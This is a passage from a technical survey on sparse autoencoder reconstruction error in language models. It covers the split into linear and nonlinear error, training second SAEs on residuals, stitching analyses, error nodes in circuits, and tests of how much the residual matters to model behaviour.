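Engels and colleagues ran several more tests of whether the split has practical meaning. They first applied the norm test to the activation, the reconstruction, the whole error and its two components, for 329 SAEs. Nonlinear error scored clearly lower than linear error, which they read as evidence that it contains fewer features that the SAE has yet to learn. But linear error is by definition a linear function of the activation, whose squared length is easy to predict, so it was likely to score well whatever caused it. The threshold example also shows that a known feature can score poorly.

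Next they trained a new SAE on each component of one SAE's error, using about 100 million tokens. The original SAE had 16,000 atoms and an L0 of about 60, and the two components of its error were about equally large. The new SAE for the nonlinear error reached an FVU of about 0.59, and the one for the linear error reached about 0.54. They also had Llama 3.1 70B describe 1,000 atoms from each new SAE and then predict from the description alone whether an atom would be active on a given text. The predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the SAE trained on linear error.

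Both differences are in the expected direction but small. If linear error consisted mainly of missing features and nonlinear error contained hardly any, the gap in variance explained would probably be wider than 46 versus 41 per cent.

To measure how much each component matters to the model's predictions, they also replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus one component of the error. They then measured how much this reduced the extra cross-entropy loss caused by using the reconstruction alone. Each component reduced it by roughly as much as its size would suggest, with perhaps slightly more for linear error. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore hurts the model's predictions, though the experiment cannot show where that error came from.

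### Better encoders and earlier components

If nonlinear error came mostly from an encoder that picks the wrong atoms or coefficients, a better encoder with the same dictionary should reduce it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which encoders like those of ordinary SAEs were too simple to find good sparse codes even for a fixed dictionary. It replaces the encoder with five rounds of

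h_new = TopK(Sh + W(x − b))

where h is the current list of coefficients, W and S are learned matrices, and TopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values. The matrix S allows active atoms to lower the scores of atoms that overlap with them, much as subtraction does in matching pursuit.

Engels and colleagues froze the atoms of the Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 and used gradient pursuit instead of the encoder to choose the coefficients, with the same number of active atoms on each token. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but FVU_nonlinear stayed almost constant. They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

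This is good evidence against a poor encoder causing most of the nonlinear error, but it does not rule out introduced error from other sources. Gradient pursuit had to use the same atoms, so it could not correct any that were tilted or blended. It also had to leave out weak features whenever a token had more features than the permitted number of atoms. Rerunning gradient pursuit on the frozen dictionary with limits of 60, 120 and 240 atoms, and recomputing FVU_nonlinear each time, would separate these possibilities. A steep drop as the limit rises would suggest that the limit was the cause.

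Information from elsewhere in the network helped a little more. In Gemma 2, the activation after layer 20 is the sum of the activation after layer 19 and the outputs of layer 20's attention and feed-forward blocks. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of these components to predict the error at layer 20. Each explained 6 to 10 per cent of the total error and 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error. This could help someone trace how information moves through the model, because it attributes part of the unexplained error to known atoms.

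A regression on the reconstruction x̂ predicted 50 per cent of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading because they compute nonlinear error from x̂. Nonlinear error is L(x̂) − x̂ by the identity above, so the regression is predicting part of x̂ from itself.

### Could nonlinear error hide features?

If the conjecture that MP-SAEs can find features in the dark matter is right, nonlinear error may instead contain features that can be detected only after subtracting others.

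Subtracting a strong feature can remove its interference with a weaker one. Suppose the strong feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 5, and the weaker one has direction (0.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes inner products gives the weaker feature a score of 3 even when it is absent. After the strong feature is subtracted, the score is zero when the weaker feature is absent and equals its strength when it is present. With only two features, the linear readout (0, 1.25) would also work, since it is orthogonal to the strong feature. With many more features than dimensions, no linear readout can cancel all the interference.

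*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents the MP-SAE's better reconstruction on vision models as "indirect evidence" that it captures some of these hidden features. The paper also reports that the MP-SAE used increasingly varied combinations of atoms as the number of picks grew, while ordinary SAEs kept reusing similar ones. The researchers attribute this variety to structure in the representation rather than to extra capacity.

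Neither observation is strong support, because an encoder that exploits chance overlaps, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded MP-SAEs do, would reconstruct better and would probably also use more varied combinations of atoms. The gradient pursuit result also counts against the rival view, since gradient pursuit also works by successive subtraction.

The rival view could still be right despite this last objection, because gradient pursuit used a dictionary trained with an ordinary encoder. Such a dictionary may have no atoms for features that its encoder could never detect. A proper test would be to train an MP-SAE and an ordinary SAE on the same activations, match their L0, and compare FVU_nonlinear. To support the rival view, the MP-SAE would need a lower value, and its additional atoms would have to detect properties that the ordinary SAE misses, ideally on data with known features in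 superposition. At present, the simpler explanations, such as a limit on active atoms and overlap with absent features, do not require a new kind of feature.

### What the labels allow a user to conclude

A high linear share means that a linear map of the activation could recover much of the error. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense path alongside the SAE for this reason. A high share does not by itself show that features are missing, because an SAE that only shrinks the activation x to 0.9x also leaves a linearly predictable error. The evidence for missing features is stronger if the linear error falls as the dictionary grows at a fixed L0, and stronger still if the added atoms respond to identifiable properties. Changing the training data can provide similar evidence. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller and less linearly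 predictable error than Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs.

A high nonlinear share means no linear map of the same activation could restore that part of the residual. A user can't infer from this that the SAE introduced the error, that the network has nonlinear features, or that a larger dictionary wouldn't help. To attribute the error to the SAE, one has to change something about the SAE and see the error fall. One can vary the thresholds, the number of active atoms and the coefficients while keeping the atoms frozen.

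The label "dense" has the weakest support because nobody measures that term directly. Its estimate for layer 20, about 0.03, is the difference between a floor extrapolated to infinite width and a line assumed to stay flat to infinite width. A small change in either fit could double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

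## Training a second dictionary on the residual

Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on an SAE's errors to study those errors, but the same step can also extend the dictionary. The user freezes the first SAE, trains a second one to output an estimate ê of the error e = x − x̂, and uses x̂ + ê as the new reconstruction.

Training a second dictionary on the first SAE's residual gives a longer list of atoms and a smaller residual, but the new atoms are hard to interpret. They may represent features the first SAE lacks, or they may only correct its mistakes on features it already has.

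### A form of boosting

Statisticians call this boosting or, in regression, stagewise fitting. Each new model fits the residual left by the earlier ones, which stay fixed. If the current reconstruction is F, the loss ½|x − F|² falls fastest when F moves in the direction x − F, so the residual is the natural target for the next model. Plain matching pursuit does the same with one atom per stage. Retraining both dictionaries together would correspond to the refit in OMP.

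Published versions differ in what the second encoder receives. In the version by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, it receives the residual. If u is a row of the second encoder, and the first SAE has atoms dᵢ, coefficients hᵢ and offset b, then

u·e = u·x − u·b − Σ hᵢ(u·dᵢ)

When the second encoder reads the residual, each active atom in the first SAE lowers the scores of second-encoder rows that point in a similar direction. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) instead give the second encoder the original activation and use the first SAE's error only as the training target. After training, their two SAEs amount to one wider SAE, with no subtraction between stages.

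Their reconstruction loss is also the same as if they had added new atoms to the old dictionary and trained only those, because |x − (x̂ + ê)|² = |e − ê|². They tried this alternative on one domain with randomly initialized atoms, and it explained the same share of variance with an L0 of 64 instead of 61. Any difference between the two methods must come from details such as whether old and new atoms compete for the same active slots.

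### What freezing costs

The earlier SAE has no labrador atom, so its dog atom tilts towards labradors. If p is the dog direction and c is the labrador direction, the SAE reconstructs every dog as p + 0.2c. This leaves an error of 0.8c on labradors and −0.2c on other dogs.

A second SAE with one spare atom would learn c, which would reduce the mean squared error per dog token from 0.16 to 0.032. The remaining error comes from dogs that aren't labradors, and c can't correct it because coefficients can't be negative. With another spare atom, the second SAE could learn −c and activate it on those dogs, but this atom would only undo the tilt of the dog atom. Joint training would have needed two atoms, p and c, instead of three.

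Koriagin and colleagues found a similar drawback on transcripts of United Nations debates. With the first SAE frozen, the combined reconstruction left 22.6 per cent of the variance unexplained. Fine-tuning all the original atoms on the debates left 15.0 per cent, but on general web text it lowered the explained variance from 71.9 to 51.5 per cent and raised L0 from 50 to 81. Freezing the original atoms prevents this damage and keeps any labels researchers have given them valid.

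Gadgil and colleagues found that training in stages appeared to improve stability. They trained eight SAEs in sequence, each on the residual of the ones before, and compared them with one wide SAE that had the same total number of atoms and a similar L0. They measured stability by taking each atom's highest cosine similarity with any atom from four other training runs, then averaging over all atoms.

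| Model | Variance explained: first SAE alone | One wide SAE | Eight stages | Stability: one wide SAE | Stability: eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 87.5% | 94.6% | 96.1% | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M | 90.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.5% | 0.27 | 0.58 |

The Pythia result is weaker than it looks. Each of the eight stages can use 128 atoms, so up to 1,024 atoms can be active for an activation with 768 entries. The wide SAE also seems to have trained badly, since its stability score of 0.20 is close to the 0.17 or so that random directions would get with this many atoms and dimensions. The staged version has a more powerful encoder too, because it subtracts between stages. The comparison therefore suggests that stages make a large dictionary easier to train, but it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. On Gemma, the eight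 stages took 125 hours to train and the wide SAE took 60.

Later stages tended to learn narrower atoms. In Pythia-160M, for example, an atom in the first SAE responds to programming vocabulary in general, and one in the eighth responds to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java". The extra atoms did not consistently make it easier to detect a concept from a single atom. On Pythia-70M, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 75.9 per cent for news topics but fell from 71.1 to 68.2 per cent for programming languages. Boosting did not cause the absorption seen in MP-SAEs. On Gemma, the absorption rate was 0.20 per cent for the eight stages, 0.23 per cent for the wide SAE and 0.60 per cent for the first SAE alone.

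### Adding a domain to a general SAE

Koriagin and colleagues used a second SAE to extend a general dictionary to specialized text. They started with an SAE they had trained on educational web pages for layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, and a Llama Scope SAE for the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For each domain, they trained a second SAE with only 1,024 atoms on a billion tokens, allowing an average of five active atoms per token. They left out the decoder's offset, so the second SAE adds nothing when none of its atoms is active.

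| Text | Model | Variance explained, before → after | Cross-entropy figure, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 57.1% → 71.6% | 0.935 → 0.767 |
| Chemistry | Llama | 55.1% → 70.2% | 1.208 → 0.995 |
| Russian | Qwen | 45.5% → 72.5% | 4.716 → 2.060 |
| Russian | Llama | 65.7% → 71.3% | 2.538 → 2.411 |
| UN debates | Qwen | 69.3% → 77.4% | 2.464 → 2.279 |
| UN debates | Llama | 66.8% → 75.6% | 2.350 → 2.240 |

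These gains amount to between 16 and 50 per cent of the variance that the first SAE left unexplained. They are largest where the first SAE performed worst. In a further test with Qwen, explained variance for Japanese rose from 34.8 to 69.5 per cent.

The cross-entropy figures are harder to interpret. Koriagin and colleagues define them as the change in loss when reconstructions replace activations, but the value of 2.385 for Qwen on general text looks more like the loss itself. If so, the 56 per cent drop for Russian doesn't mean that the second SAE removed 56 per cent of the loss that reconstruction added. We would need the unmodified model's loss to calculate that share.

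On general text, adding a second SAE changed explained variance by less than 1 per cent and L0 by at most one, but only after enough training. With fewer than 100 million training tokens, the second SAE could reduce explained variance by up to 31 per cent. The paper gives both 50 million and 200 million tokens as the point where this interference becomes minimal, so performance on general text is worth tracking throughout training.

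Several second SAEs can also be combined. Qwen's SAE explained 77.0 per cent of the variance on UN debates with the chemistry, Russian and UN dictionaries all added, compared with 77.4 per cent with only the UN dictionary added. Koriagin and colleagues trained each dictionary without subtracting the output of the others, so any component that two dictionaries shared would be counted twice in the sum. The small loss suggests that this rarely happened.

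The new atoms respond to recognizable topics, such as diplomatic terms and peacekeeping operations for UN debates, and compounds, reaction types and naming conventions for chemistry. Koriagin and colleagues looked up the most similar atoms in the first SAE for five of the chemistry atoms. The closest matches for an atom about oxygen responded to numerical thresholds, names of people and phrases about risk. An atom for energy values in chemistry had a more related match, which responded to chemical reactions.

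An automated test scored how well a description of each atom predicted where that atom was active. The new atoms averaged 0.75 and the old ones 0.67. But the test used chemistry text for the new atoms and general web text for the old ones, so the difference may come from the text.

Part of the improvement could also have a simpler cause than missing features. If Russian text shifts all activations in one direction that the first SAE misses, a single atom active on every Russian token could correct most of the error. Adding the average Russian error to every reconstruction would show how much of the gain this explains, but Koriagin and colleagues did not include this baseline.

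### Training on the domain from scratch

The alternative is to train a new SAE on the domain alone. For *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby collected about 195,000 medical questions and answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At the same L0, these explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's SAEs. Some of the medical SAEs' atoms responded to infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and femur fractures. The Gemma Scope atoms the paper lists for comparison responded mostly to common words such as "often", "used" and "a".

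The remaining error and its squared length were also less linearly predictable. The researchers conclude that a domain-specific SAE of reasonable size can learn every feature the domain requires.

That conclusion is too strong. A known feature that falls below its threshold also leaves mostly nonlinear error, and absent features in superposition can do the same. The paper also reports a higher FVU_nonlinear for the clinical SAEs, so nonlinear error was a larger share of the activations' variance even though total error was smaller. Since nonlinear error comes from the SAE's output, an SAE that reconstructs more can also produce more of it.

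Nobody has compared training an SAE for a single domain with adding a second SAE to a frozen one on the same model and domain. The nearest evidence is from Koriagin and colleagues, where full fine-tuning explained 83.7 per cent of the variance on chemistry and a frozen SAE plus a second one explained 71.6 per cent. Training for a single domain therefore probably gives a better reconstruction. It may also need less data, since the clinical SAEs used 49 million tokens and each second SAE used a billion. But with up to a million atoms and so few tokens, such an SAE needs to be tested on text it hasn't seen.

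A second SAE also inherits the first one's mistakes, which are likely to be more common on unfamiliar text. Dorrell found that real SAEs met his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but failed them more as the test data became less like the training data. A general SAE's errors on chemistry may therefore contain a larger share of patchable mistakes than its errors on web pages. The main reason to train a second SAE anyway is to keep the general SAE and any work that already depends on its atoms.

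### New atoms and finer versions of old ones

A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily cover more features, because some of its atoms may be finer versions of those in a smaller one. In 2024, Bussmann and Leask used a method called stitching to separate these atoms from ones that cover new features. They inserted each atom of a 1,536-atom SAE into a 768-atom SAE for the same layer of GPT-2 small and measured the change in error.

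If the inserted atom has direction d and coefficient a, the squared error on a token changes by

a² − 2a(d·e)

The atom helps only if d·e > a/2, meaning the residual still contains more than half of what the atom adds. An atom that duplicates an old one fails this test because the smaller SAE has already reconstructed most of its contribution.

| Highest cosine with an atom of the smaller SAE | Atoms that lowered the error | Atoms that raised it |
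|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less ("novel") | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 ("reconstruction") | 281 | 598 |

Inserting all 657 novel atoms reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest atom in the smaller SAE was only 0.35. When the "make sure" atom was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, twice the rise in the larger SAE's error. This is good evidence that the smaller SAE lacked something. Cosine similarity alone is a rough guide, though, since a third of the atoms above the threshold also reduced the error.

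The follow-up *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found novel atoms in larger SAEs for Gemma 2 2B as well, but with a threshold of 0.4. It also identified atoms that resemble several of the smaller SAE's atoms at once. If a small SAE has atoms for "blue" and "square", a larger one can learn "blue square" and use one active atom instead of two. The combined atom adds no new information.

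To find atoms that combine several directions, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the 49,152 atoms of a GPT-2 SAE, treating each atom as a data point. The new SAE rebuilt each atom from about four of its own and explained 55 per cent of the variance across the atoms. An atom for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. An equal mixture of four orthogonal atoms has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so a threshold of 0.7 would classify it as novel. A better test is to run OMP on the new atom with the old dictionary and measure how much of it a few old atoms can rebuild, using a random direction as a baseline.

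Stitching can't be applied directly to a second-stage SAE. Training has already fitted its atoms to the residual, so patches reduce the error just as missing features do. But a second-stage atom is less likely to be a patch if it matches an atom identified as novel by stitching in a larger SAE trained on the original activations.

### Telling a missing feature from a patch

Overlap and joint activity together rule out several explanations. If the first SAE reconstructs only 90 per cent of a feature's strength, the second can learn a copy of the atom that is active whenever the original is, with a ninth of its coefficient. If the first SAE misses the feature when it is weak, the copy is active only when the original is inactive. The patches in the dog example are harder to recognize.

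| What the second-stage atom does | Cosine with the related first-stage atom | Active together? |
|---|---|---|
| Represents an unrelated missing feature | near 0 | about as often as chance |
| Represents labradors | 0.2 | only when the dog atom is active |
| Corrects the dog atom's tilt on other dogs | −0.2 | only when the dog atom is active |
| Restores strength lost to shrinkage | near 1 | always |
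| Restores a feature that fell below its threshold | near 1 | never |

Koriagin and colleagues found that their second-stage atoms overlapped less with the old atoms than new atoms from the other methods they tried. This is evidence that the second-stage atoms are not simple copies of old ones, but they could still be patches like the one for the dog atom. The low overlap also comes partly from the method itself, because a good first SAE leaves little of its active atoms' directions in the residual.

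Joint activity adds little information when two atoms are similar. In the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied, among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87 per cent of the variation in how similarly the two atoms activated. Joint activity is more useful for atoms with low overlap, where it identifies those that depend on a first-stage atom. It can't distinguish the labrador atom from the patch, since both are active only on dogs.

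Joint retraining can separate them. The user unfreezes both SAEs and continues training on the same data with a penalty on the number of active atoms or the size of their coefficients. Without a penalty, the patch can remain, because the three atoms already reconstruct every dog activation exactly. A penalty on coefficient size removes the dog atom's tilt, and the patch is no longer needed.

However, retraining also changes the labrador atom. Writing a labrador as p + c takes coefficients that add up to 2, while a single fused atom along p + c has a coefficient of only √2, about 1.41. The labrador atom therefore turns 45 degrees towards the dog direction. This follows from a more general result by Dorrell that no atom in an optimal dictionary is active only when another atom is active. A user who judged whether atoms survived retraining by direction alone might wrongly discard the labrador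 atom, although it is still active on the same tokens.

Retraining only the decoder is a weaker test, because a redundant atom cannot stop being active while its encoder is fixed. Bussmann and Leask combined novel atoms from several SAEs and retrained the decoder for 100 million tokens with the encoders fixed, and most directions changed little.

Whether the patch recurs across random seeds depends on which SAE the user retrains. If only the second SAE gets a new seed, the patch is likely to reappear, because the first SAE still makes the same mistake. Retraining both is better but may not be enough, since any SAE without a labrador atom benefits from tilting its dog atom. The eight-stage SAEs for Gemma had a stability of 0.583, almost the same as the first SAE's 0.581. Their later atoms seem to recur about as reliably as the early ones, but this doesn't rule out patches, because they can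 recur too.

Changing the width or type of the first SAE is more informative. A labrador atom should then appear in one stage or the other, and the patch should disappear once the first stage has its own labrador atom. Any dominant first principal component should be removed before the runs are compared, because massive activations can prevent atoms from recurring for unrelated reasons.

Some second-stage atoms may each cover part of a feature that varies along a curve or surface, rather than being new features or patches. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models such features. In one regime of the model, an SAE uses so many atoms on them that it learns far fewer features than it has atoms. The paper's discussion of whether real SAEs do this is only preliminary. A group of overlapping second-stage atoms that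 are active on neighbouring values of one quantity, such as dates, would be a warning sign of this problem.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. More data of the same kind may therefore not help when a second-stage atom is always active together with a first-stage atom. The user needs to find or write text in which one of the suspected features occurs without the other.

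## Testing what the residual does in the model

Even if a residual contains real features, the model may not use them. To find out whether it does, researchers change or remove the residual and run the rest of the model.

### Why size does not settle importance

Let m be a number computed from the model's output, such as its preference for "go" over "goes" as the next word. Let g be the gradient of m, which gives the rate at which m changes with each entry of the activation. For a small residual e = x − x̂, replacing x with x̂ changes m by about

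−g·e

The effect therefore depends on the residual's direction as well as its length. If the residual is e = (3, 0.3) and the gradient is g = (0.01, 1), the two entries of e change m by 0.03 and 0.3. The second entry has 1 per cent of the squared length but causes 91 per cent of the change. *How Vector, Matrix, and Tensor Representations Shape Reconstruction Error* (2026) derives an exact formula for the change, using the average gradient along the line from x to x̂. By this formula, a larger error does no extra harm if m is insensitive to the added part.

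The gradient differs between inputs, so some researchers average derivatives over many texts. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) uses a matrix J that maps a small change in the activation to its average effect on the model's final layer. It calls the directions that J amplifies most "live" and the rest "quiet". At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it counts 1,536 of the 2,304 dimensions as live. A user could test whether the residual e favours live directions by comparing |Je|²/|e|² with the same ratio for random vectors.

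*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that live directions, the ones J selects, can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The model may also use quiet directions. For example, a direction that raises an output in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a small component with a large effect. The researchers used J to find a direction for each word the model might say, and studied the part of the activation that a few of these directions can build. This part holds only a small share of the variance. When the researchers suppressed this part, the model struggled with complex internal reasoning but still wrote fluently, so a test on ordinary text could miss the effect.

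The gradient formula also fails for large changes. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. *Activation plateaus* describes a similar pattern between two inputs, where the output stays nearly constant for most of the way and then changes suddenly. Doubling an error can therefore add almost no damage, or it can far more than double the damage.

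### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

The most direct test is substitution, which runs the remaining layers on x̂ instead of x. Besides the rise in cross-entropy, researchers often report the KL divergence,

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

where p and q are the probabilities of each possible next token before and after the substitution. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so it can miss other changes. Suppose the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones 0.4 and 0.1. If the substitution swaps the probabilities of the two wrong tokens, the cross-entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

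According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues found that removing the residual can harm a model about as much as cutting its training compute to 10 per cent. In vision, *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) tested a detector on 40 categories of images. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random anomalous image above a random normal one, fell from 0.872 to 0.837 when it used only SAE reconstructions. Since guessing scores 0.5, the detector lost about a tenth of its advantage over chance.

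Such a loss has at least two possible causes. The residual may contain information that later computation depends on, or the reconstruction may be so unlike a normal activation that later computation goes wrong even though nothing important is missing.

### The dispute over "pathological" errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether substituting SAE reconstructions does more damage than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. He called the SAE errors pathological because the reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap remained when he changed only one token, so errors accumulating across tokens could not explain it.

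The random points were a weak baseline, however, because they spread the change evenly over all directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may be more sensitive to those. For a small change δ, the KL divergence is about ½δᵀFδ, where the matrix F describes the model's sensitivity. Suppose that 10 of 100 directions hold 90 per cent of the variance and have a sensitivity of 10, while the other 90 have a sensitivity of 1. Evenly spread noise then meets an average sensitivity of

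(10 · 10 + 90 · 1)/100 = 1.9

while noise with the same covariance as the activations meets

0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 1 = 9.1

Noise with realistic covariance would do almost five times as much damage as evenly spread noise of the same length. An SAE error concentrated in the high-variance directions would therefore look pathological compared with evenly spread noise, even if nothing else about it were unusual.

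Heimersheim and Mendel had already found that evenly spread noise affects GPT-2 much less than noise with realistic covariance. They did not test SAE errors, and their baseline was flawed because moving each activation towards a randomly generated one also subtracts part of the original activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, removed this flaw by using the difference between two other activations, either real or randomly generated with realistic covariance. They reproduced Gurnee's gap with evenly spread noise, but against the new baselines, SAE errors were no longer unusually harmful on average. At layer 6, errors from SAEs with different L0 values caused nearly the same KL divergence as the randomly generated baseline, but the match varied considerably between layers. Engels and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they write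 that the effect disappears in these follow-up studies.

SAE errors may still be harmful. If features are directions, the difference between two real activations is a combination of features, so adding it to a third activation does damage. An SAE that left out ordinary features could easily do as much harm. The damage also varies between tokens, which averages don't show. Gurnee found that many substitutions did about as much damage as random changes, while others did far more.

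Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output. These left large errors that had little effect on the predictions. When they lengthened the errors without changing their direction, the KL divergence stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. Training can therefore move errors into directions where they have little effect on the output up to a certain length.

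Some evidence also suggests that reconstructions are unlike normal activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE atoms, matching some of the statistics and geometry of real ones. The artificial activations lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, so smaller changes were enough to affect the output. But these were new combinations of atoms, and a reconstruction of a real activation may behave differently.

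More recent work tests particular behaviours instead of average damage. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested how well the effects of single features predict the effect of intervening on several together. It compared six SAEs at one point in Gemma 3 1B on copying, subject–verb agreement and identifying the indirect object of a sentence. FVU was almost unrelated to whether the predictions had the right sign, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. A score for how poorly the separate effects add up correlated with the sign errors at 0.27 to 0.43. Six SAEs at one site are too few to settle the matter, but a low FVU is clearly not enough reason to trust predictions about interventions.

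### Error nodes in circuits

Attribution graphs keep the residual in the calculation as error nodes. Like input tokens, these nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backwards stops there. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that adding the errors back makes the replacement model behave exactly like the original, but only on the input used to compute them.

Even an empty dictionary would give this exact match, because its reconstruction would be zero and the error node would contain the whole activation. The useful evidence of a dictionary's quality is therefore how much of the behaviour the atoms explain without the error nodes.

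Sparse feature circuits, a method by Marks and colleagues, measure this by replacing every node outside the circuit with its average value. If m(C) is the result with only circuit C intact, m(M) the result for the full model and m(∅) the result with every node averaged, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Shi and colleagues report that about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the circuits they interpreted were smaller and had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes for the running activation, the sum that the model's layers add to, severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit relied on error nodes that nobody had interpreted.

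Keeping the old error node after an intervention can also give wrong predictions, because the residual changes with the activation. For example, an SAE with atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) that keeps only the larger coefficient reconstructs x = (1, 0.99) as (1, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 0.99). If an intervention lowers the first entry by 0.02, the reconstruction jumps to (0, 0.99). Adding the old residual gives (0, 1.98), but the true activation is (0.98, 0.99). The true residual is now (0.98, 0), and this change cancels the jump in the reconstruction.

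Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that removing one feature in real TopK SAEs changed which atoms were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Li compared two ways of predicting the new coefficients in Pythia-70M. The standard method kept the same atoms active, and its median error was 74 per cent of the size of the true change. Li's method reselected the active atoms, which lowered the error to 12 per cent.

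Li then inserted the predicted coefficients into the model, kept the old residual and compared the resulting change in verb preference with the true one. The more accurate coefficients gave a mean error of 0.285, worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change, while the less accurate ones gave 0.146. Because the residual did not change to match, atoms that switched on or off had too large an effect on the activation. The output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients rise smoothly from zero, atoms that switched on or off contributed very little to the change in the activation.

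### Ablating the residual and restoring later features

In 2025, researchers studied the error nodes in Gemma 2 2B's circuit for subject–verb agreement. Their prompts included "The girls that the assistants hate", after which the model should prefer "go" to "goes". The circuit contained a series of error nodes at the last word, followed by a feature for plural subjects at layer 18. The researchers suspected that the model builds this feature over several layers and that the SAEs leave the unfinished versions in their residuals.

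To test this, they replaced the residuals at the last word with their averages in all but the last two layers, which reduced faithfulness to 0.13. They then restored some of the later features to their original values while leaving the residuals averaged. If the residuals mattered only because the model uses them to compute those features, restoring the features should reverse the drop in faithfulness.

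Restoring the 25 most influential features at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. Much of the damage therefore passed through these features, but the original idea of a single plural-subject feature was too simple. The result doesn't show that the residuals contained unfinished versions of these features, because they could instead have contained other, complete features that the SAEs had missed and that the later features depend on.

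A commenter on the project suggested testing the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. If only the nonlinear part mattered, the reason might be that it keeps the reconstruction close to normal activations. Without it, later layers would receive unfamiliar inputs and fail to compute the features, even if the residual contained no information about the subject.

Inserting residuals from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, such as "girl" instead of "girls", shifted the model's preference towards the other verb form. A residual that only kept activations normal would not have this effect. Both explanations could still be partly right, because the experiment did not separate the two parts of the error. Even a purely nonlinear effect could come from missing features in superposition.

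A stronger test would replace the residual with one from another sentence, whose subject has either the same grammatical number as the original subject or the opposite number. Both kinds of replacement are real residuals, so they should disturb the activation to a similar degree. If only residuals from opposite-number sentences change the predicted verb, the model must be using information about number from the residual.

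The project also revealed two problems with measuring the effects of ablations. First, faithfulness becomes unstable when the model has no clear preference, because its denominator is then close to zero. The average faithfulness of one circuit fell from 0.83 to 0.53 when the researchers kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. Second, other parts of a model can compensate for a small ablation, so a weak effect does not prove that the removed residuals were unimportant. Averaging the residuals in a few neighbouring early layers had little effect, but averaging them across layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

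### Probing the residual

Probing tests for information in the residual without changing the model. The researchers who studied the agreement circuit also trained linear probes to detect who had made a statement, whether it was true, and combinations of such properties. At first, probes on the residual did better than probes on the full activation. When they trained the probes with regularized logistic regression instead, accuracy rose in every case and the full activation gave the best results. The residual's apparent advantage probably came from how they had trained the first probes.

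A linear probe can do better on the residual than on the activation because the SAE that produces the residual is nonlinear. For example, if an SAE drops a known feature only when it is weak, the residual along that feature's direction is non-zero only when the feature is weak but present. A linear probe can detect this with one threshold on the residual but not on the activation, where weak values lie between two thresholds. Here the SAE has made existing information easier to read, so a fair comparison also needs a nonlinear probe on the activation.

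*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) applied probing to membership inference, in this case determining whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and its residual and trained a detector on each. In controlled experiments on Pythia models, detectors trained on the reconstruction performed worse, but those trained on the residual recovered much of the lost evidence.

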